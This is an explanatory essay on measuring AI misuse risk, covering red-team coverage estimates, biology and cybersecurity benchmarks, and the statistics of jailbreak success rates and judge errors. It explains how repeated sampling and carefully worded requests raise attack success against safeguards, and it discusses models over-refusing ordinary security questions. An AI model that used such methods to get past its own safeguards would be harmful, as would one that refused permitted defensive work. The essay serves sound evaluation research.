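Red-teamers usually aim for coverage, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes as a comprehensive view of the harms a system could cause. One team's findings don't show what share of those harms it has found, but comparing the findings of two independent teams can give a rough estimate. Software engineers use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that the total is likely to be higher when many faults were found by only one inspector than when many were found by several. The estimate helps managers decide whether to stop inspecting.

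The same arithmetic could apply to misuse scenarios. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that team A finds 30 types of scenario, team B finds 24, and 12 types appear on both lists. Team A found 12 of team B's 24, or half. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the scenarios, team A probably found about half of those too, which makes the total about 60. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{12} = 60,$$

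where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers each team found and $m$ is the number they have in common. Together the teams know of $30 + 24 - 12 = 42$ types, so about 18 remain undiscovered.

An estimate from such small numbers is imprecise. A common correction adds one to each count and gives about 59, with an approximate 95% range of 42 to 75, so the teams might have found almost everything or little more than half. If the teams found no items in common, the basic formula divides by zero. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's paper on working with AI, describes a case where a review found 12 defects and the AI model that built the system had found none of them. The corrected formula gives a total of 12, but the data can't support the conclusion that no defects remained, because the model had found nothing to compare with the review.

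Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the probabilities that teams A and B find scenario $i$, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be their averages over all $N$ scenarios. With large numbers and teams that work separately, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b + \operatorname{cov}(a,b)}.$$

If scenarios that are hard for one team to find also tend to be hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate falls below $N$. In the example, suppose another 40 scenarios exist that neither team could have found because both worked from the same list of harms. The true total is then 100, but the formula still gives 60 because the scenarios each team found haven't changed.

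Two teams could realistically leave the same harms off their lists. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that an attacker, human or automated, who searches a predefined set of harms can't discover one that the developer left out. In a current model with downloadable weights, Gaikwad found harms in response to non-English prompts that English-language tests missed. Two teams that tested only in English could have very similar lists and still miss all of these. Using teams with different instructions, languages and professional backgrounds would make them less likely to miss the same harms, although it could not rule this out.

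The estimate can also be too high. If organisers assign fraud to one team and cyberattacks to the other to avoid duplication, the lists will overlap little even if both teams find nearly everything in their own areas. Organisers might also count all deceptive emails as one type, or separate fake bank messages from fake messages about wages. Finer categories usually reduce the overlap and raise the estimate, so organisers should settle the categories before they compare the lists.

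With more than two teams, evaluators can use versions of the method that allow for some problems being harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example from software testing in which six batches of reports contained 12 different bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch, and the method predicted a total of 24. These versions reduce the bias from unequal difficulty, but they still can't count a scenario that no team could find.

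*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to AI. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure, rather than estimating how many kinds remain. The classic estimate of this probability, due to Good and Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions include five kinds of failure that each occurred once, the estimate is 0.5%. A developer who keeps checking this estimate and stops testing when it looks low may stop too early by chance. Li and colleagues correct for this with a limit that stays valid whenever the developer stops.

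The method has been tested on simulated data and on records of people using AI to write software. It suits a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will meet a new problem. It is less suitable for measuring deliberate misuse, because very few ordinary sessions involve a serious attempt at harm. A developer could therefore obtain a very low limit on the rate of new problems from ordinary sessions without testing the misuse that matters most. An attacker would also be searching for the failures that ordinary users seldom encounter.

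## Building questions and tasks that cover the threat

After defining a misuse and recruiting people who understand it, evaluators write the questions and tasks. A test can include only a small part of what an attack would require, so its score depends on which parts the writers chose. Evaluators can check the test's content validity, meaning how well those parts cover the threat, before testing any model.

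### Matching items to demands

The evaluator lists what the attack would demand of the attacker, assigns each test item to a demand, and looks for demands that no item covers. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) built such a list for bacterial weapons in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*. They divided an attack into broad categories, such as producing an agent, then into elements, and then into tasks. Each task has queries, which are things an attacker might need to know, and each query has prompts, the exact words an evaluator sends to the model. Since every prompt belongs to a task, evaluators can see where in the attack a model would help most.

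Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) fill in this structure in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*. They gathered over 7,000 candidate items by writing prompts, red-teaming and searching existing benchmarks, and kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, poor items and items that would not reveal uplift.

Ackerman and colleagues think earlier biology benchmarks gave too little attention to low-skilled attackers and to steps that aren't biological, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection. They also warn that an average over unconnected questions can hide a dangerous ability. For example, on a test with twelve questions on each of four tasks, one model might answer three questions correctly on every task, while another answers all twelve on one task and none on the others. Both would score 25%, but only the second might be able to guide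 someone through a whole task.

The map also helps explain why low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Since the chances at each step multiply, an attack can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. If a novice would almost certainly fail at one step without help, and a well-run test finds that the model can't help with it, the attack will almost certainly fail. A high score doesn't guarantee success, because the attack may still fail at a step the test omits.

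A map of test coverage can reveal gaps only in the demands it lists. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biology tests into a grid with rows for knowledge and experimental design, and columns for public tests and two kinds of private tests. One of the six cells is empty, which readers can see immediately. But the grid has no row for obtaining materials or handling samples, so it doesn't show that tests of those are missing too. Meta acknowledges that its tests don't cover every capability that could matter in real use.

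Completing the list is hard because, as far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. Benchmark builders have to rely on past cases and deduction, but they can at least publish what they left out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, gives an example in which a developer links a virology test to a specific novice threat and states that the questions don't specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

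### Three biology tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. The pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and a Brazilian university, and consulted virologists on the questions. A typical question describes the virus, the cells, the conditions and what the researcher has observed, then asks for the most likely problem. Many questions include images. The writers wanted questions that nobody could answer with a web search, including some on knowledge that scientists usually pick up from colleagues. In April 2025, TIME reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

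The expert average depends on the version of the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, also from SecureBio. Anyone who claims that a model "beats virologists" therefore has to specify the questions, the scoring and the virologists.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. In its ProtocolQA section, the model has to fix errors planted in published laboratory protocols. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) question how closely planted errors resemble real ones and point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

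Question format also matters. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions largely saturated by June 2025, with leading models close to the maximum score. Two months later, OpenAI reported results on 108 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA set that it had rewritten to require short written answers. All the models it tested scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates.

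*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its threat model for biology runs from the initial idea through designing, building and testing an agent to releasing it. The researchers deliberately left gaps in the coverage because a complete public test would itself help attackers. They asked about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it, and experts removed questions they considered sensitive.

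Li and colleagues used 122 of the removed biology questions to check whether the public ones were a reasonable substitute. Two models got similar scores on both sets, before and after the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. This suggests that the public questions stand in well for more sensitive questions of the same type. It doesn't show that either set predicts practical help, and two models are a small sample.

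The table compares the three tests with some demands of a biological attack.

| Demand | Virology Capabilities Test | LAB-Bench | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Specialist virology | General laboratory biology | Hazardous topics |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Yes, from a description | Yes, with planted errors | Only facts about methods |
| Hands-on skill | No | No | No |
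| Acquiring materials | No | No | Only facts |
| Keeping a project going for months | No | No | No |
| Releasing an agent | No | No | Mostly historical facts |

All three tests also consist of separate questions. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) calls this a limitation of the Virology Capabilities Test, which doesn't include follow-up questions. SecureBio designs each test to measure one capability, then combines tests into a suite that covers a route of attack. The suite can cover demands that a single test misses, provided that somebody builds tests for them.

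*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) filled part of the gap with tasks in which a model uses software to do steps of laboratory work. In one task, the model writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores, while nine human experts averaged 0.20 out of 1. Some of the experts' mistakes were in programming rather than biology, so the comparison doesn't measure biological skill alone.

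The researchers also ran the robot task in a real laboratory with an older model, o4-mini-high, and harmless DNA. All three attempts succeeded, a better rate than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because a person kept returning error messages to the model until its program ran, whereas in the simulation the model didn't always check its own work. The computer-based test had underestimated what the model could do with a little help. But the robot did the pipetting, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can teach a person to pipette. Liu and colleagues also say their benchmark doesn't cover every step towards acquiring a hazardous DNA sequence.

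### What a question set can settle

Ho and Berg reviewed biological testing at eight AI developers, four of which had published nothing about whether they did any. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the biological evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Ho and Berg found the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because it targets practical knowledge relevant to making viruses. They thought WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz.

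Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests barely addressed two of the sceptics' main objections, that attackers need manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Neither objection is decisive, though. They note that virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. Since the tests did cover a good part of the process and models were doing well on them, Ho and Berg agreed with Anthropic's decision to add protections to Claude Opus 4.

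SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* responds to critics who think only laboratory trials are worth running. It accepts that trials provide stronger evidence, but an informative one costs millions of dollars, and developers would release new models before anyone could repeat it. A question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun, so evaluators can use it on every new model. Question sets can also rule out a capability, because a model that does badly despite a serious effort to draw out its abilities probably lacks the knowledge and poses little of the corresponding risk.

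SecureBio develops such tests, so it has an interest in defending them. But its argument about cost is sound, and it concedes that the link between scores and harm is poorly understood. Its argument that the tests can rule capabilities out has become less useful for the most advanced models, because it only works when a model does badly. It still applies to small or specialised models, whose developers may have no other affordable evidence. SecureBio also warns that a mistaken reassurance would be much more harmful than a false alarm, so an evaluator should try harder to raise a low score before relying on it than to lower a high one.

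### Puzzles, networks and real software

In cybersecurity, evaluators can often have a model carry out the attack itself on a system built for testing, but their tasks vary greatly in how much of an attack they cover.

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system, and recovering it proves that the attack worked. Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 professional-level puzzles in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. Scoring is simple and objective, but a puzzle always has a flaw to find, and it usually ends where a real intruder would start moving through the network.

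Meta tested four open-weight models on both puzzles and a longer task. The models solved 17.5% to 27.5% of the Cybench puzzles, but none fully broke into any of ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training platform, even though the evaluators told them the intermediate steps. When a model failed a step, the evaluators gave it the answer so that it could try the next one. On average, the models completed 41% to 54% of the steps. The machines may have been harder than the puzzles, but the results show why a developer shouldn't treat success at separate steps as success at a whole attack.

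Simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, test whether a model can connect the steps of an attack. The Last Ones, a range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a 32-step attack on a fictional company. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the network was small and weakly defended. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted attack route.

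With their safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cyber range Zero Energy in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists demands that the test left out. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond. It also had no real users or cloud services, although most organisations now rely on the cloud. A configuration error let the models skip a step that the designers had included, which was to break into the outer systems before reaching the protected ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

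Some tasks avoid artificial flaws by giving the model real software with a known vulnerability. The evaluator checks whether the model's attack works on the vulnerable version but fails on the patched one. These tasks closely resemble one part of a real attack, but like puzzles, they often omit the rest of the network and its defenders. A suite that combined them with cyber ranges would cover more of the threat than either does alone.

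### Realistic requests

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that even good coverage of technical skills would not be enough, because risk also depends on whether attackers would adopt a capability and how much harm they could do with it. Its main example is phishing. Researchers have shown that models write convincing fraudulent emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Writing the emails may never have been the difficult part. One earlier analysis holds that scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of fluent writing measures a skill that those scammers don't need.

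Lukošiūtė and Swanda also think evaluators make requests few attackers would make. They wrote 100 requests for help with specific technical tasks, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Each request has a neutral version, such as a question about a bug in some code, and a version that states the malicious purpose. They compared how often three models complied with these requests and with requests from two other benchmarks, HarmBench and CyberSecEval 2.

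| Model | HarmBench | CyberSecEval 2 | Purpose stated | Neutral wording | Correct answers, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

An evaluator who used only HarmBench would have concluded that these models refuse most requests for help with cyberattacks. But many of the neutral requests are also ordinary questions from programmers and administrators, so compliance of 90% or more doesn't mean that the safeguards failed nine times in ten. A model that refused all of these requests would be much less useful to defenders. The models also complied far more often than they gave a correct answer, as the last column shows.

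The paper's own content map shows that none of the 100 requests covers gaining initial access to a system, moving through a network, or acquiring resources for an attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda explain that they chose methods for which they could write detailed requests and check the answers automatically. Gaps often arise this way because evaluators tend to write the items that are easiest to score.

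The paper's judgement that this kind of misuse posed only moderate risk is out of date. It concerned chat assistants from 2024, and by December 2026 The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) described recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. Those attacks also strengthen an objection the paper considers, that evaluators should track many capabilities because nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will adopt. The argument that a skill test can't establish risk by itself doesn't depend on which models were current.

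### How much work a response saves

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 430 tasks intended to measure how close a model's response would bring someone to a working attack. All but 14 of the tasks are based on vulnerabilities in real software. In each task, a model must explain the flaw, produce a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw exists), and write a working attack. Saebo and colleagues treat every explanation as safe and every working attack as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify, so three security experts rated each one on a four-level Task Weaponization Score.

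| Level | What a correct proof of concept gives an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw can be triggered, but no useful control |
| 2 | Some control, too limited to achieve the attacker's goal |
| 3 | A powerful, reusable capability that still needs work |
| 4 | The goal itself, or something that needs only trivial changes |

The main analysis counts levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky. When two experts rated the same item, they chose the same level 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether it was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Agreement on safe versus risky is good enough for comparing models over hundreds of tasks, but a verdict on any single borderline request is much less certain.

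To check the score, the researchers had two AI models attempt working attacks with and without a correct proof of concept.

| Proof of concept | DeepSeek without it | DeepSeek with it | MiMo without it | MiMo with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 (24 tasks) | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| Level 4 (27 tasks) | 15 | 26 | 21 | 26 |

The proofs of concept helped in every case and greatly reduced the number of tokens the models used. But the experiment also shows that the Task Weaponization Score differs from uplift. If an attacker has work $W_0$ left before receiving a response and $W_1$ left afterwards, the response saves $W_0 - W_1$, while the score estimates only $W_1$. A level 4 response to a very easy problem might save almost nothing, because there was little work to begin with. MiMo had already solved 21 of the 27 level 4 tasks without help, so it gained less at level 4 than at level 3, whereas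 DeepSeek gained more.

Saebo and colleagues also didn't compare the models with other sources of help. Many of the tasks come from a public archive of known attacks, where an attacker might find the same code. They ran the tasks without internet access, which makes comparisons between models fairer but means the test can't measure what a model adds to a web search.

Of the ten models tested, five proprietary ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request for a proof of concept or a working attack. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and they succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. The benchmark combines correct compliance and correct refusal into a measure called refusal quality:

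$$\text{refusal quality} = \text{correct compliance rate} + \text{correct refusal rate} - 1.$$

A rule that answered every request for an explanation and refused everything else would score 0.733. No model did better, although this rule ignores how dangerous each proof of concept is. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with 0.724. Claude Opus 4.8 even refused less risky proofs of concept more often (93.0%) than riskier ones (75.8%), a pattern that a single overall refusal rate would not show.

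### When every model passes

A test that every new model passes can no longer rule anything out, because evaluators know the result in advance. It also stops distinguishing between models. In a standard statistical model of testing, a question that a model answers correctly with probability $p$ provides information about its ability equal to

$$I = p(1-p).$$

A question provides $p(1-p)$ units of information about a model's ability, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is largest when $p$ is 0.5. A test of 100 such questions provides 25 units, but if the model has a 99% chance on every question, the total falls to 0.99. The margin of error on the ability estimate is then about five times as wide, because it is proportional to one over the square root of the information. When scores are this close to the maximum, one model could be much more capable than another and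 still score only a fraction of a point higher.

A test can stop being able to rule out a danger well before it saturates. If a developer was reassured because models scored below expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, that reassurance ended once models passed the experts' score of 22.1%. o3 scored 43.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement, so the test could still rank models. By December 2025, Cai described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated".

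Cyber tests have followed the same course. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. By May 2026, leading models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in a test suite that AISI uses to estimate the length of task models can complete, even with a token limit. AISI said that without the limit, it could no longer make that estimate reliably.

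AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cybersecurity test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts, although the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. A test with an all-or-nothing goal can go from impossible to saturated between one model and the next, so developers get no warning. Recording how many steps each model completes, as Meta did with its practice machines, would show progress earlier.

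When models saturate a test, evaluators can replace it with a harder one. SecureBio suggests running the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so that evaluators can keep a continuous record as they retire each test. But models are improving so quickly that they may soon saturate the replacement too, and harder questions on the same subject won't fill gaps in what the test covers. A virology test could be so hard that every model fails it and still not measure whether an attacker could obtain the materials.

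A saturated test can still detect a loss of ability. Li and colleagues, for example, used WMDP to test a method for removing hazardous knowledge from models. One model's biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that a drop like this doesn't prove that the dangerous capability is completely gone, or that nobody could restore it.

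## Scoring attacks on a model's safeguards

Testers of safeguards make harmful requests, often altered by an attack method, and report how many succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a team that reports a success rate of 0.65 for its new attack method and 0.40 for an older one. The judge counted more successes for the new method in this experiment, but whether the method is better in general depends on what the two rates estimate and how well they estimate it. The same is true when a developer claims that one model is safer than another.

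### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate usually counts goals, not attacks. An attacker might send one prompt or five hundred to get help with a phishing website, but the goal counts once either way. A researcher can therefore raise the rate just by allowing more attempts per goal.

To say exactly what a rate estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model with three parts, $\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$.

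| Part | What it specifies | What evaluators have in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria, $s$ | Which responses count as undesirable: $s = 1$ if a response does, 0 if not | A judge, $J$ |
| Goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$ | Which harmful requests the claim covers, and how common each is | A finite list of requests |
| Conditions, $\mathcal{C}$ | What the attacker knows, has and may do | The set-up of the experiment |

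If the model $L$ gives one response to each request $P$, the estimand is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(P); P) = 1\right],$$

the probability that a request from the distribution gets an undesirable response. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly, and the attack success rate is an estimate of it.

Two rates support a comparison if their estimands are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate validly measures its own estimand. They liken a failure of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that enrolling more patients would not fix.

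Sampling error adds to these problems. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, note that common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests. If 75 of 150 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The success rate also depends on test conditions. When they ran one attack on one model with small differences in formatting, filtering and numerical precision, it varied between 71% and 85%. It was 47% without a system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Researchers often omit such details from their papers, along with the instructions given to testers, so readers may think that two different tests are the same.

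### One response or 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their attack method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two rates estimate different things, because Huang's team generated one response to each request with Greedy Coordinate Gradient but 392 with their own method, eight under each of 49 settings. A program then chose the most promising of the 392 for the judge.

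The effect of extra attempts follows from the same arithmetic as the query budgets of automated attackers. If each response independently succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$. A request that works once in a hundred tries is therefore almost always a failure under the first count and a success under the second. The published figures can't show which method is better. A fairer comparison would have given the older method 392 attempts too, using the prompts it had produced along the way.

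The formula applies to each request separately, so the average rate for one response does not determine the rate for many. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate is then 0.20 for both one response and the best of 49. If instead all 100 requests succeed one time in five, the rate for one response is also 0.20, but the rate for the best of 49 is almost 1. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they reran the experiment. On the 13B chat model, the rate for single responses stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made responses more random, because the randomness gave many requests that would otherwise always fail a small chance of success.

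A large comparison by Chu and colleagues (2024) raises the same problem. They tested 17 attack methods and counted a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave the plain, unaltered requests only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts each on Llama 2 7B Chat, with a very random setting, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best attack method in the original study had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. But a researcher who wants to show that a sophisticated method works should first show that it beats asking repeatedly. (These models date from 2023, so the figures say nothing about how well current models resist attacks.)

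Counting the best of many attempts is legitimate when a real attacker could make that many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats success within $N$ attempts as a quantity worth estimating for its own sake. In its tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Which method is more effective therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, and an evaluator should take that number from the threat model. The number will be small, for example, if the developer closes the attacker's account after a few suspicious requests.

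Feng and colleagues also predict the success rate for many attempts from a smaller number. They assume that the success probabilities of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

$$1 - \text{ASR}_N \approx (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a},$$

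where $n$ is the number of attempts the evaluator made and $a$ depends on how many requests have a very low chance of success. If half the requests succeed within 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.4, for example, the formula predicts that about 80% will succeed within 1,000. In their tests, predictions from 100 attempts missed the actual rate at 1,000 by an average of 1.66 or 1.25 points (the paper gives both figures), compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method. The fitted curve holds only for one combination of model, attack, judge and set of requests. It also predicts what the judge will count as a success, including the judge's mistakes.

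### "Harmful" requests that are harmless

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Even when the models were not attacked and gave only one response to each request, they complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with 80% or more in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not harmful. For example, one request in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

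Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. That version prohibited political campaigning, including campaign materials targeted at specific demographic groups. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not break it for two. The other seven were borderline. Many of the requests begin with "Can you", so a model could answer by saying that it can, without producing anything. Others don't say who the campaign is for, or even that it is political.

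Llama 3's responses show how misleading a score on these requests could be. The model refused the one clear violation, a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. It answered the other nine in some form, though in three cases it only offered to help and asked for more information. A judge that counted every non-refusal as a success would have given the attacker nine out of ten. Chu and colleagues had reported that political requests had the highest success rate of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 0.80, despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

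Chouldechova and colleagues classified the ten requests themselves, and they don't report whether independent raters would agree. Several borderline cases depend on whether general advice "facilitates" campaigning, and the policy doesn't define "facilitates." This is a problem for the score, because a judge can't consistently apply a rule whose meaning is unclear.

Even if every request were harmful, a higher success rate in one category would not show that the model is more vulnerable there. The requests about crime might be easier for the attacker than those about hate speech. If the requests in each category came from real users' conversations, the comparison would show how often the model complies with each type of harmful request in practice.

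Test sets can also make a model look safer than it is. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found an unusual number of openly incriminating phrases, such as "commit identity theft", that even unskilled criminals seldom use. A model could learn to refuse such phrases and get a low attack success rate without resisting carefully worded requests any better. Lukošiūtė and Swanda likewise found that the models they tested complied more often when a request did not state its malicious purpose. Beyer and colleagues add that training a model on requests similar to those in the test will make it look more robust than it is. Harmless requests in a test set have the opposite effect, raising the attack success rate, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

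### When the judge is wrong

Evaluators usually have a program judge the responses, often another language model. Its errors affect the score in two ways. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the judge counts a success when the response really meets the criteria. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it counts a success when the response does not. A share $\alpha$ of responses really meet the criteria, and the judge counts a share TPR of these. The remaining $1-\alpha$ do not, and the judge wrongly counts a share FPR of those. The expected score is therefore

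$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates in this table reproduce their figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
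| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 |
| Expected score | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

Model B looks 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge's error rates differ between the two models' responses. This happened even though the same judge scored both models with equal accuracy. If the error rates were the same for both models, the judge would rank them correctly on average, but the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$.

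Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If half of all attacks succeed, an increase that large lowers the measured success rate by 12 percentage points.

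False positives matter most for well-protected models. If Model B's true rate were 0.01 instead of 0.5, its expected score would be $0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.30 \times 0.99 \approx 0.31$, and nearly all the counted successes would be false. Sampling many responses makes this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 harmless responses about 98% of the time, so the attacker would almost always appear to succeed against a model that never helped. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses, so false successes would build up more slowly.

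*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this effect in 6,642 human-labelled responses to attacks on four models. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate took the best of many responses. After correction for false positives, it had the lowest rate of the attacks compared. Four published judges often did little better than chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer, so their agreement was not reliable evidence that a label was correct.

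The near-chance result probably makes the judges look worse than they are in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. It also means the data can't show how many real successes the first judge missed. It's unclear, too, how many of its flags were false. The paper's counts imply that 22% of the flagged responses were harmful, but the percentages printed beside them imply 78%. The 22% figure fits the paper's statement that responses became rarer as their harm rating rose.

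### Correcting the score

If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For Model A this gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5$, and for Model B $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5$, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and shows that a judge with Model B's error rates overestimates true rates below 0.75 and underestimates those above.

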